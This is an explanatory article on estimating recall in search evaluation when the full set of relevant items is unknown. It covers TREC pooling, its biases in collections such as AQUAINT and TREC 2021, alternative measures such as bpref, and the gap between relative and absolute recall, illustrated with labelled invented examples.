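# Measuring Recall When the Full Set of Relevant Items Is Too Large to Annotate

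## What recall is and why its denominator is unknown

Recall measures how complete a search is. It is the share of the relevant items in a collection that the search finds. The items may be documents, passages or web pages, and the relevant ones, usually a minority, are those that satisfy the query. Recall matters most to people who need to find nearly everything, such as a lawyer who has to hand over every file bearing on a case, a medical reviewer who collects all the trials of a drug, or a patent examiner who looks for earlier inventions. It is usually paired with precision, the share of the returned items that are relevant.

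An evaluator can calculate precision by reading the search results. Recall also requires the total number of relevant items, including those no search has found, and for a large collection nobody has that count. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, state that with large and changing collections the total is typically unknown and recall "cannot be computed". Evaluators still publish recall figures, but these are estimates or substitutes that can differ greatly from true recall.

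### Judgments, the relevant set and the two formulas

A judgment is a label, given by a person or a model, indicating whether an item is relevant to a query. The simplest judgments are binary. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which compares ways of labelling with language models, represents them as a function B(q, d) that equals 1 if document d is relevant to query q and 0 if it is not.

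A relevance label depends on what the searcher wants to know, which the query expresses only roughly. A University of Cambridge lecture illustrates this with a sentence saying that at the heart of a speech was an attack on the wine lobby for downplaying the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. The sentence closely matches a query such as "red wine white wine heart attack" but is useless to someone who wants to know whether wine protects the heart.

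Judges also need a fixed standard, because the standard decides how many items count. The best-known standards come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search systems on common data. Under the traditional TREC rule, as UMBC's *Test Collections* lecture gives it, a document is relevant if it contains anything the judge would use in writing a report on the topic. NIST's *2020 Deep Learning Track* page describes a finer scale, from 0 to 3, for that year's data. A whole document counts as relevant at grade 1, but a passage needs at least grade 2, because grade 1 means only that the passage is on the same general topic. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* counts 1,666 passages that the judges graded 2 or 3 and another 1,940 that they graded 1, so accepting grade 1 would have more than doubled the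 number of relevant passages.

The relevant set is all the items in the collection that satisfy the query under the chosen standard, whether or not anybody has ever looked at them. Its size is written R. If a search returns n items and r of them are relevant, then

precision = r / n

recall = r / R

These are the textbook definitions. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, write them with sets, dividing the overlap of the returned set and the relevant set by the size of one or the other. Most search systems rank a great many items, so an evaluator usually cuts the ranking off at some position k and counts only the relevant items above the cut, r(k):

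recall at k = r(k) / R

A Birkbeck lecture recommends recall at k for archives, where a user may go through the first hundred results and want to know what fraction of the relevant material they have seen. When k is smaller than R, even a perfect search cannot score above k / R. If the collection has 400 relevant items, recall at 20 cannot exceed 5%.

Both formulas have the same numerator, which an evaluator finds by judging the returned items. The number of returned items, n, is known. R is the number of relevant items in the whole collection, including those the search did not return. Each of those that a judge overlooks lowers the estimate of R and makes the search look better than it is.

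### An invented example

In an invented example, a collection of 100,000 items contains 1,000 that are relevant to a query, but the evaluator does not know this number. Two search systems, A and B, each return 500 items for the query, and 200 items appear in both sets of results.

| Group of items | Items | Relevant | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by A | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Returned by B | 500 | 240 | 48% |
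| Returned by both | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Returned by at least one | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Returned by neither | 99,200 | 600 | 0.6% |
| Whole collection | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

True recall is 300 / 1,000, or 30%, for A and 240 / 1,000, or 24%, for B. Each system returned 500 items, so the highest possible recall was 50%. Precision is 60% for A and 48% for B, and the evaluator can measure both by judging 800 items. To measure recall the same way, they would also have to judge the other 99,200 items, of which about one in 165 is relevant.

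### The cost of labelling everything

Judging every document for every topic is tedious but possible with a small collection. The Cranfield collection, an early and much-copied test set, has 1,400 abstracts in aeronautical engineering and 225 topics, according to UMBC, so judging every pair would take 315,000 labels. The last retrieval collection with complete judgments that Soboroff (2010) knew of was TDT-3, built in late 1998, with 60 topics and 43,000 documents, or about 2.6 million topic-document pairs.

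Modern collections are much larger. *MS MARCO* (2016), a dataset built from questions people typed into Bing, has 1,010,916 questions and 8,841,823 passages. In *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval*, Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) round these to 1 million and 8.8 million and calculate that a complete annotation would require 8.8 trillion judgments.

For a smaller collection of Wikipedia passages, they paid human raters seven cents to check one passage against one query. At that rate, annotating a single MS MARCO question in full would cost about $620,000, and the whole dataset more than $600 billion. They also paid about $3,000 for GPT-4 to filter some 250,000 passages and word the queries, a little over one cent per passage. At that rate, one question would still cost about $100,000.

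A model at a thousandth of the price would reduce the cost to about $100 per question, but labeling errors would still be an obstacle. A judge that wrongly accepts one in every thousand irrelevant passages would accept about 8,800 of them per question across MS MARCO, while a typical question probably has only dozens or low hundreds of relevant passages. The resulting estimate of R would be useless because most of the accepted passages would be irrelevant.

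In practice, evaluators label a very small part of the collection. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants in the passage task ran their systems on 200 queries. NIST chose 54 of these for judging, and its judges made 11,386 judgments, mostly on passages near the top of the participants' rankings. The 54 queries and 8.8 million passages form some 477 million pairs, so the judges saw about one pair in 42,000. Every other passage is an unjudged item, which the usual scoring treats as not relevant.

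Estimating R by judging randomly chosen passages is difficult because relevant passages are so rare. Rassin and colleagues estimate that on MS MARCO, finding a single relevant passage for a query would take roughly 16,000 random judgments on average. They derive this from the TREC data, which contains 11,386 relevant passages for 54 queries, or about 210 per query. They estimate that the TREC procedure finds only about half of the relevant passages, so they put the true number at roughly 500 per query. Dividing the collection's 8 million passages by 500 gives 16,000.

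The estimate is too optimistic because it counts all 11,386 judged passages as relevant, including the thousands judged "irrelevant" or merely "related". Only the 1,666 passages with the top two grades count, which is about 31 per query. Doubling this to allow for the missing half gives 62 per query, or one relevant passage in a little over 140,000 of the collection's 8.8 million. The assumption that half are missing is extrapolated from a different collection, so the corrected figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. On either figure, a judge would have to read more passages to find one relevant passage than NIST's judges read for all 54 queries together. In the invented collection, where 1% of the items are relevant, finding one takes only about 100 judgments.

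### Two other quantities called recall

Recall figures are confusing partly because some people use the word for something easier to measure. Many current search systems use vector search, which converts every item and query into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's. Finding the exact nearest items requires comparing the query with every item in the collection, which is slow, so most systems use faster approximate methods. Engineers test an approximate method by running the exact search once, treating its top k items as the correct results, and counting the share of them that the approximate method also returned. They call this share recall. Its denominator is k, which is known, and calculating it requires no judgments of relevance.

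*Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues, 2026) examines how loosely this number is tied to relevance. The researchers took 250 questions, found the 100 nearest MS MARCO passages to each by exhaustive comparison, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 model mark the relevant ones. For 40% of the questions, at most 15 of the 100 neighbours were relevant, and for three questions none were. An approximate index recovered 86.3% of the nearest neighbours on average, but 93.2% of the relevant ones among them. For questions with fewer than 20 relevant neighbours, it recovered 76.2% of the nearest neighbours and 90.3% of the relevant ones, because many of the neighbours it missed were irrelevant.

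Vector-search recall can thus penalize a shortcut too heavily. It also doesn't detect failures of the embedding itself. Kuffo and colleagues give the example of an ambulance emoji that is relevant to a query but that the embedding places far from it. The exact search misses the emoji, so the shortcut isn't penalized for missing it too. Their improved measure, which counts only relevant neighbours, also deliberately leaves out such items, because its purpose is to evaluate the shortcut. If system A in the invented example were a vector search whose shortcut returned exactly the 500 nearest items, its vector-search recall would be 100%, but its recall would still be 30%.

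The other use arises from datasets with a single label per query. Craswell and colleagues count 6,980 queries and 7,437 labels in the ordinary development set of MS MARCO, or just over one label per query. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) explains that human assessors picked the relevant passages from the ten that Bing had ranked highest. The passages they marked are relevant, but others may be too, and nobody checked the vast majority of them.

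When an evaluator knows of only one relevant passage per query, R is in effect set to 1, and recall at k can only be 0 or 1. Its average over many queries is the share of queries for which the search found the labelled passage. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark of language models, sensibly calls this quantity success@30 rather than recall, and reports 54.1% for BM25, a standard keyword-matching method. This means that for about half of the queries the top 30 results contained a passage that somebody had marked as relevant, not that BM25 finds about half of the relevant passages. Kuffo and colleagues found that some MS MARCO questions have more than 100 relevant passages, and for those a single label covers less than 1% of the relevant set.

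The two would agree if somebody drew the labelled item at random from the relevant set. System A in the invented example would then find it with a probability of exactly 30%, and the average over many queries would come close to average recall. But a random draw requires first finding the set's members without favouring the conspicuous ones, which is the expensive search described above. Labels taken from the top of an existing engine's ranking favour items that search engines find easily, and Rassin and colleagues found that such labels can put competing systems in the wrong order.

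### What the evaluator has to work with

The evaluator of the invented collection has the budget to read the 800 items that A and B returned between them, but none of the remaining 99,200. Reading the 800 gives the precision of A and B and shows that R is at least 400. R could logically be as high as 99,600, though only in the absurd case where every unread item is relevant. The recall of A could therefore be anything from 0.3% to 75%, and that of B anything from 0.24% to 60%.

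## Pooling: judging only what several systems retrieved

An evaluator who reads the 800 items that A and B returned, and treats the other 99,200 as not relevant, is already using pooling, the most common remedy. Search systems miss different relevant items, so an item that one system ranks too low is often near the top of another's list. Reading what many systems rank highly should therefore find most of the relevant items while requiring people to read only a tiny fraction of the collection. Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed the method in a 1975 report on an "ideal" test collection. NIST was the first to build large collections this way, in the TREC evaluations it has run since 1992.

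### Building a pool

Soboroff, in *Overview of TREC 2021*, describes the procedure, which has changed little since the 1990s:

1. NIST publishes a collection and a set of queries, which it calls topics. Research groups run their systems on every topic and send in ranked lists of results. One system's lists for all the topics make up a run.
2. Each group names the runs it would most like NIST to judge. NIST works out how many runs it can afford and takes the same number from each group, in the group's order of preference.
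3. For each topic, NIST takes the top k items of every chosen run. The number k is the pool depth, traditionally 100.
4. It merges these items and removes the duplicates. The result is the pool, and the systems whose results went into it are the contributing systems.
5. A judge labels every item in the pool, without knowing which system retrieved it.
6. The scoring software counts every item outside the pool as not relevant.

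Overlap between the systems reduces the number of documents to judge. For TREC-8 in 1999, NIST pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs for each of 50 topics, a total of 355,000 results. Voorhees reports in *What Gets Measured Gets Done* that the judges had 86,830 documents to read.

The relevant items that the judges find form the gold set, and its size replaces R. With A and B as contributing systems and a pool depth of 500, the invented collection has a pool of 800 items and a gold set of 400. A's measured recall is then 300 / 400, or 75%, and B's is 240 / 400, or 60%. A is still ahead, but both figures are two and a half times the true values, because the denominator leaves out the 600 relevant items that neither system returned.

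Precision does not have this problem. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper explain the difference in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*. If a system contributed to the pool and is evaluated no deeper than the pool depth, the judges have read every item above the cut-off, so further judging cannot change its precision. Its recall is still an estimate, because deeper pooling can only add to the gold set, which lowers recall at that cut-off or leaves it unchanged.

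### What the pool has to contain

Counting unjudged items as not relevant does little harm if the pool holds nearly all the relevant ones. Soboroff calls the judgments from such a pool "essentially complete". Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) state a weaker condition in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*. For comparing systems, the gold set may be incomplete as long as it does not favour one way of searching over another.

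The weaker condition does not make the contributing systems' recall figures accurate. In a random sample of 400 of the 1,000 relevant items, A would have found about 30%, which is its true recall. A pool cannot provide such a sample for its contributors, because it contains only what they found.

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined how far TREC's mid-1990s collections met these conditions. Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool. Donna Harman of NIST independently found relevant documents outside the pool. Soboroff reports that they were concentrated in topics that already had many known relevant documents and were spread evenly across the runs. This pattern explains both of Zobel's findings.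 If every run loses credit for about the same number of relevant documents, the ranking of the runs stays the same, but recall is overestimated for all of them because its denominator is too small.

Zobel also simulated shallower pools by discarding judgments. According to Buckley and colleagues, the quality of the collections fell substantially at depth 10 but not at depth 50. Later TREC organizers sometimes pooled to depths below 100, but they did not go below 50 for collections meant for reuse.

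### Leaving out one contributor

A pooled collection is expensive to build, and the expense is justified only if researchers can keep using it to evaluate systems developed after the judging ended. A collection that scores such systems fairly is called reusable. Zobel devised a way to check reusability without new judging, now known as the leave-out-uniques test. The evaluator takes one contributing run, removes from the gold set the relevant items that only that run added to the pool, and rescores the run. The new score is what the run would have received if it had not contributed to the pool. Repeating this for every run and averaging the losses gives a rough estimate of how much lower a new system would score because it did not contribute.

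In the invented example, if the evaluator leaves A out of the pool, the gold set loses the 160 relevant items that only A found. That leaves B's 240, of which A found 140, so A's recall falls from 75% to 58% and B's rises to 100%. If the evaluator leaves out B instead, B's recall falls from 60% to 47% and A's rises to 100%. Whichever system is left out looks worse, so two contributors are far too few for a reusable collection. Even so, 58% is almost twice A's true recall of 30%, because the gold set still lacks the 600 relevant items that neither system found.

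TREC collections have dozens of contributors, and their organizers usually apply the test to mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of average precision over all topics. To calculate average precision for one topic, the evaluator adds up the precision of the list down to each relevant item and divides the sum by R, or in practice by the size of the gold set. A relevant item that the system missed adds nothing to the sum, so the measure depends on recall as well as on the order of the results.

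Using an older form of average precision, Zobel found an average loss of 0.5% for the TREC-5 collection, with a maximum of 3.5% for any run, and an average loss of 2.2% for TREC-3. Groups often submit several similar runs, so a document that only one group found may not be unique to any single run. NIST therefore adopted a stricter version of the test that removes everything only one group contributed. With this version, the average loss for TREC-8 was 0.8%. Replacing the judges or the topics shifts scores by about as much, so Buckley and colleagues treat losses of this size as noise. Average losses were larger for some of TREC's cross-language collections, at 6.3% and 8.0%. Buckley and colleagues attribute these to low participation in some of the languages.

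The test compares the contributors with one another, so it cannot reveal an item that all of them missed. If B were an exact copy of A, neither would have unique items and the test would show no loss, although the gold set would hold only 300 of the 1,000 relevant items. So although a large loss is a reliable warning, a small one may mean only that the contributors search in similar ways.

### TREC-8 after twenty years

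Judging what new kinds of systems retrieve is a stronger test. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) ran this test on the TREC-8 collection, which has about half a million documents, mostly news stories, in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* Many researchers suspected that the collection would be unfair to neural systems, which can match a query with a document that expresses the same idea in other words. The systems that contributed to the pool in 1999 might have missed such documents.

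The researchers produced five new runs, two with the keyword method BM25 and three with neural models. They pooled these to depth 50, together with 52 of the 58 runs that NIST had received in 1999 but not judged. The pool contained 3,842 documents that nobody had labelled. NIST's judges found 158 of them relevant, compared with 4,728 relevant documents in the original gold set. They found no new relevant documents for 18 of the 50 topics. No run had more than 23 of the new relevant documents in its top 100, which is less than one for every two topics.

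The researchers then ranked all 134 runs with the old gold set and again with the enlarged one. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for precision at 10. A researcher who had used the 1999 judgments to compare these neural systems with older ones would have reached almost the same conclusions as with the enlarged set.

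This is the strongest evidence in favour of pooling, but the neural runs were not strong. The researchers trained the models on MS MARCO without adapting them to TREC-8. Two ranked below plain BM25, and the best came 52nd of 134. A better neural system might have found more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues reply that the collection would misjudge a system only if, on many topics, it found many such documents and ranked them above most of the known ones. That argument is good for MAP but weaker for recall, because a system can lose credit for any unknown relevant document it ranks above the cut-off, whatever the exact position.

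The result is also weak evidence of how many relevant documents the pool had missed. Of the newly judged documents, 4.1% were relevant, not far below the 5.4% in the original pool. The judges found few new relevant documents mainly because the runs had few unlabelled documents in their top 50. The judges have still read only about 0.3% of the collection for each topic. If one in 5,000 of the unread documents were relevant, the gold set would contain less than half of the relevant documents.

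A further experiment shows that the order of systems depends little on a complete gold set. Thirteen of the 1999 runs were manual, meaning that people had intervened, for example by rewording queries or by reading results and searching again. Only manual runs had found 1,131 of the relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and rebuilt the pool from the neural runs and the remaining automatic ones, which recovered fewer than 100 of them. The gold set lost about a fifth of its documents, yet tau against the original ranking was still 0.9818 for MAP. The manual runs were so much better than the rest that they stayed ahead on the documents they shared with others, and the automatic runs had not retrieved the lost documents in their top 100. Recall would have risen for every automatic run, but the order of systems would have changed too little to reveal the error.

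### AQUAINT and the title words

TREC-8 combined a deep pool and strong, varied runs with a fairly small collection. NIST built the AQUAINT collection in 2005, hoping to repeat that success on a larger scale. It has 1,033,461 news stories and 50 topics that NIST had already used with the TREC-8 documents. The pool drew on 50 runs, which were more varied than usual. With so many runs, the budget allowed a pool depth of only 55, but NIST's experience with older collections suggested that this would be enough.

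Most systems start from the words in a topic's title. One run, from Chris Buckley's company Sabir Research, instead took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents already judged relevant to the topic in the older collection, adjusted their weights, and searched AQUAINT with them. Its MAP was 0.266, only slightly above the median. Yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant ones that none of the other 49 runs had contributed, a higher proportion than for any earlier run in TREC's main collections. Normally only the best runs, with a person weeding out bad results, find many relevant documents that the others miss. If Sabir had not contributed to the pool, its run would have lost 23% of its score. The next largest loss was 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%.

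To find out what the other systems had overlooked, Buckley and colleagues compared the relevant documents in the two collections. They defined a measure, titlestat, of how often the words of a topic's title occur in a set of documents:

titlestat = average over the title words of (documents in the set containing the word / documents in the set)

If a title word appears in fewer documents across the whole collection than there are in the set, the denominator is the number of documents containing that word. If a title has two words, and 90 of the 100 relevant documents contain one and 50 contain the other, titlestat is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. The average titlestat over the 50 topics was 0.588 for the relevant documents in the older collection and 0.719 for those in AQUAINT. It was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics.

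Their explanation is that documents containing the topic's title words filled the pool. Systems sensibly rank these documents first, and a larger collection has more of them. On the older collection, the runs had passed most of them by rank 55 and were returning other kinds of documents. AQUAINT has about three times as many news stories, and its runs were still returning title-word documents at that rank, which kept relevant documents that used other words out of the pool. The effect was as strong for topics with few relevant documents as for topics with many. The pool depth needed therefore depends on the size of the collection.

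Titlestat alone could not prove this, because the two collections had different judges and their documents differed in kind and date. On another pair of TREC collections with shared topics, titlestat was 0.850 for web pages and 0.688 for news, yet when Buckley and colleagues searched the web pages for missing relevant documents, they found fewer than one per topic. The 405 documents are better evidence. Their titlestat was 0.530, so relevant documents with fewer title words existed, and 49 varied runs had failed to bring them into the pool.

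The problem came to light only because one contributor searched differently. NIST had no such run for the two Terabyte collections, which it built in 2004 and 2005 from 25 million web pages. Buckley and colleagues give these figures:

| Collection | Documents | Pool depth | Share of pool relevant | Average loss, leave-out-uniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 528,155 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 55 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
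| Terabyte 2004 | 25,000,000 | 85 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25,000,000 | 100 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

The leave-out-uniques test did not reveal the bias in the 2005 Terabyte collection. Most of the runs used only the title words, and even at rank 100 the retrieved documents had a titlestat of about 0.8. The runs shared the bias of the gold set, so removing any one of them had little effect. The share of the pool that was relevant was a better warning sign. When nearly a quarter of the judged documents are relevant, many other relevant documents probably remain unjudged.

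Lu and colleagues found the same symptom in ClueWeb, a later family of web collections with pool depths of only 12 to 20. Between depths 4 and 10, more than a quarter of the newly judged documents were relevant. They estimate that a fifth of the unjudged documents in the contributors' top 50 may be relevant, which would double the number of known relevant documents. Leaving one group's runs out of the pool lowered those runs' average precision by 49% on the 2009 collection and 43% on the 2010 one, compared with 4.4% on TREC-8, even with its pool cut to depth 10.

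Buckley and colleagues point out that this kind of bias works against new methods that did not contribute to the pool. Comparisons between contributors remain fair, and a new method that beats published TREC results despite the bias is almost certainly better. But a good new method may go unrecognized, particularly if it searches by meaning and so returns many relevant documents that lack the title words. The contributors' recall is also too high in absolute terms, because the relevant documents that no one pooled are missing from the denominator.

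### TREC 2021: too many relevant documents

TREC's deep learning track ran into a more basic difficulty in 2021, when its data grew but its judging budget stayed about the same. The 2019 and 2020 rounds had produced acceptable collections by judging very shallow pools, of depth 10, and then more documents that a learning program picked as likely to be relevant. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2021 the number of passages grew about 16-fold to 138 million and the number of documents almost fourfold to 11.9 million.

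NIST's judges made 13,058 judgments for the document task, or about 229 per topic. In 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of the judged documents were relevant. Voorhees reports that after 9,255 further judgments, the share of relevant documents in some topics had gone up. In a sound pool the share falls as judging continues, so judges can tell that they are running out of relevant documents, but here they had no such signal.

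The passage task gives a rough idea of the shortfall. The judges found about 65 relevant passages per query, compared with 31 in 2020. If the number of relevant passages had grown in proportion to the collection, there would have been nearly 500 per query. That estimate is probably too high, because the old collection consisted of Bing's top results for the track's own pool of queries and so contained unusually many relevant passages. But even a much smaller increase would mean that the judges found only a minority of the relevant passages in the new collection.

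Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude in *Too many Relevants* that the collection is not reusable and that recall-based measures are unreliable even for the runs that helped to build it. Suppose the judges labelled 200 documents for a topic and found 120 relevant. The true R might be 150 or 1,500, so a run that returned 60 relevant documents might have a recall of 40% or 4%. The error also varies between topics because it depends on where the judging stopped. Averaging over topics therefore gives some of them too much weight, which can put even contributing systems in the wrong order.

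Precision near the top of the ranking, where judges had read everything the contributors returned, was a poor fallback because the scores were saturated. For many topics, nearly every system could fill its first places with relevant documents, so those topics no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. In Craswell and colleagues' results table, one run has a relevant document in first place for all 57 topics. Recall at 10 does not help either, since two systems that each return ten relevant documents in their top ten have the same recall at 10 and the same precision at 10.

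The usual checks failed as well, because they compare the systems' scores. According to Soboroff, a version of leave-out-uniques showed large swings for some document runs, but small swings would have meant little. NIST later released the enlarged set of judgments. On the page that distributes it, NIST's *2021 Deep Learning Track* (2022), the organizers warn that comparing scores from the original judgments with scores from the enlarged ones is invalid. The same run gets a different recall from each because the gold sets differ.

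### The 2022 repair

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track*, describe how the organizers kept the large collection for the next round but took three measures to reduce the number of relevant items and the effort of finding them. They chose queries whose Bing results had not been used to build the collection, so that it would not be full of answers to them. They had NIST judge only passages and derived the document labels from these, which doubled the budget for passages. They also grouped near-identical passages and judged one from each group.

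NIST also began to reject queries. A judge first read up to 100 passages from the depth-10 pool and dropped the query if at least half of them were relevant or if none were. The remaining queries went through further rounds of judging. NIST accepted a query once the judge had read at least 150 passages and found more than three relevant ones, with fewer than 40% relevant overall. Of 229 candidate queries, NIST kept 76.

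The organizers say they are "more confident" that the collection is reusable and can tell systems apart. The results support the second claim. On the track's main measure, which rewards good ordering of the top ten passages, the best neural run beat the best traditional run by 125%, up from 36% the year before. Craswell and colleagues caution that harder queries and real progress may both have contributed to the larger gap.

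The case that the judgments are complete is weaker. A query could pass with 39% of its judged passages relevant, about seven times the share in TREC-8's pool. Part of that gap is harmless, because the selection program looks for relevant passages, but the judges may still have stopped early. The rules also exclude the queries with the most relevant passages, so the collection cannot be used to measure how well systems do on broad questions, where finding everything is hardest. When Buckley and colleagues considered using only narrow topics in 2007, they noted that the results would apply only to narrow searches.

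### Other ways to score unjudged items

The convention is to score every unjudged item as not relevant, but Lu and colleagues describe the alternatives. One estimates the missing labels, for instance by assuming that relevance declines smoothly down a ranking. The others leave the labels blank and change the scoring.

Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees introduced bpref, short for binary preference, in 2004. It ignores unjudged items and asks how often a system ranks an item judged not relevant above one judged relevant. If the gold set has G items, then

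bpref = (1 / G) × the sum, over the known relevant items retrieved, of (1 − n / G)

where n is the number of items judged not relevant that stand above the relevant one, counting only the first G of them. Suppose the gold set has four items and a system returns, in order, a relevant item, an unjudged one, one judged not relevant, a relevant one, another unjudged one and a third relevant one. The three relevant items contribute 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the one it missed contributes nothing, so bpref is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. Average precision, which counts the two unjudged items as failures, gives 0.5.

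A simpler variant deletes the unjudged items from the ranking and applies an ordinary measure to the rest. Lu and colleagues cite a comparison by Tetsuya Sakai in which some standard measures, used this way, separated systems better than bpref did. But deletion can overrate a new system. If the system's top ten contains two known relevant items and eight unjudged ones, its precision over the two that remain is 100%.

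Neither ignoring unjudged items nor counting them as irrelevant corrects recall. When recall is computed over everything a system returned, an unjudged item adds nothing to the numerator under either method, and the denominator is the same incomplete gold set. Ignoring unjudged items also cannot correct a bias in the judged ones. On the Terabyte collections, bpref and MAP used the same judgments, and documents containing words from the topic titles dominated those judgments. The two measures' nearly identical rankings of the systems were therefore not good evidence that pooling still worked, although they seemed to be at first.

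The remaining option is to report the uncertainty as a residual. The evaluator scores the run twice, first counting every unjudged item as not relevant and then counting every unjudged item as relevant, and reports both scores. This works well for precision. Suppose that in the invented collection only B contributed to the pool, so the judge has read only B's 500 items. A returned 200 of these, of which 140 are relevant, and 300 items that nobody has judged. Its precision must lie between 28% (140 / 500) and 88% (440 / 500), and the true value is 60%.

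The same procedure can give a range that misses the true recall. The gold set has 240 items. If A's 300 unjudged items are all irrelevant, A found 140 of 240, or 58%. If they are all relevant, it found 440 of 540, or 81%. A's true recall, 30%, lies outside this range because the calculation leaves out the 99,200 items that neither system returned, any of which may be relevant and so belong in the denominator. Including them lowers the minimum recall to 140 / 99,440, or 0.14%, and leaves the maximum at 81%. Lu and colleagues find that ranges for recall-based measures are typically very broad unless almost every item in a run has a label. They advise researchers to report measures that do not depend on R alongside those that do.

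## Relative recall and absolute recall

The pooled figures of 75% for A and 60% for B are shares of the gold set, which evaluators call relative recall. Absolute recall is the share of the whole relevant set that a system retrieves. Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, define relative recall as the number of relevant documents one system retrieves divided by the number retrieved by at least one system. They warn that a system can have high relative recall while its absolute recall is close to zero.

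### How the two are related

Suppose that a system finds f relevant items for a query, and that h of them are in the gold set, which has G items. The relevant set has R items. Then

absolute recall = f / R

relative recall = h / G

coverage = G / R

and, because f and R cancel,

relative recall = (f / R) × (h / f) ÷ (G / R)

Relative recall equals absolute recall, multiplied by the share of the relevant items the system found that are in the gold set, and divided by coverage. For a contributing system, that share is 1 because all the relevant items it found are in the gold set, so relative recall is absolute recall divided by coverage. In the invented collection, coverage is 400 / 1,000, or 40%, so A's absolute recall of 30% gives a relative recall of 30% ÷ 40% = 75%.

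Relative recall overestimates absolute recall when the gold set contains a larger share of the relevant items a system found than of all relevant items, and underestimates it when that share is smaller. An evaluator who knew the gold set's coverage could convert the relative recall of a system that contributed to the gold set into absolute recall, but calculating coverage requires R, the total number of relevant items.

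### Comparing contributors on one query

Many evaluators accept that they will never know R and argue that relative recall is good enough for comparing systems. *QO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about events reported in articles, takes this view. In one part of the benchmark, 1,376 of 16,414 candidates received a judgment and 614 entered the gold set. The paper argues that measuring recall reliably requires the gold items to be correct, and 94.1% of them are, while only precision requires the gold set to be complete.

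The argument holds for contributors on a single query. The evaluator divides the absolute recall of A and of B by the same coverage, so the ratio between them stays the same. A found 1.25 times as many relevant items as B, and its relative recall of 75% is 1.25 times B's 60%. The difference between the scores changes, however, from 6 points in absolute recall to 15 points in relative recall. An evaluator can therefore report that A found a quarter more relevant items than B, but not what share of the full relevant set those extra items make up.

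Even this depends on the cut-off. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* describes a TREC procedure in which each system returns 1,000 documents per topic, but the traditional pool depth is only 100. A contributor's relevant documents between ranks 101 and 1,000 are in the gold set only if another contributor ranked them in its top 100. For recall at 1,000, the middle term is therefore below 1 for contributors too, and it differs between them.

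### Averaging over queries

Evaluators rarely publish results for one query. They average over dozens or thousands, and coverage varies from query to query. Suppose that A and B both contribute to the pools for two other queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant items | 100 | 1,000 | |
| Items in the gold set | 90 | 200 | |
| Found by A | 45 | 160 | |
| Found by B | 63 | 100 | |
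| Relative recall of A | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Relative recall of B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Absolute recall of A | 45% | 16% | 30.5% |
| Absolute recall of B | 63% | 10% | 36.5% |

A has the higher mean relative recall, and B has the higher mean absolute recall. Relative recall is absolute recall divided by coverage, which multiplies every score on query 1 by 1.1 and every score on query 2 by 5. B's lead of 18 points on query 1 grows to 20, while A's lead of 6 points on query 2 grows to 30. Query 2 therefore has more influence on mean relative recall, even though the evaluator knows less about its relevant items.

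The order of the systems can reverse only if coverage differs between queries and different systems do best on different queries. Both conditions are common. Voorhees calls the relevant documents missing from TREC's judgments "highly skewed across topics".

Evaluators can avoid the reversal by adding up the counts before dividing. Over both queries A found 205 relevant items and B found 163, so their relative recall is 71% and 56% of the 290 known items, and their absolute recall is 19% and 15% of the 1,100 relevant ones. The ratio of A's recall to B's is the same in both cases. However, this measure differs from averaging recall across queries because queries with many relevant items dominate it, and A is the better system by this measure. Counting the queries that each system wins also avoids the reversal for contributors, because the same system wins each query under both kinds of recall.

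### Systems outside the pool

A third system, C, searches the invented collection in a different way and did not contribute to the pool. It finds 400 relevant items, but only 120 of them are in the gold set. Its absolute recall is 40% and its relative recall is 120 / 400, or 30%. The identity gives the same result: 40% × 30% ÷ 40% = 30%. C has the highest absolute recall of the three systems but the lowest relative recall, less than half of A's.

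AQUAINT's pool favoured documents containing the topic's title words, which biased its gold set against systems that searched differently. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for missing labels in seven widely used test sets. For each of 3,657 queries, they pooled the top ten passages from 25 systems, filtered out the obviously irrelevant ones, and had two copies of a language model debate each of the rest, with people settling the disagreements. The number of known relevant passages rose from 6,976 to 36,800.

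On average, 17.1% of the passages in a system's top ten were relevant but counted as wrong under the old labels. The share was 6.5% for Contriever, one of the weakest systems, and 22.3% for MuGI, which rewrites the query before a keyword search. Twenty of the 25 systems moved by at least one place in the ranking when Ban and colleagues rescored them.

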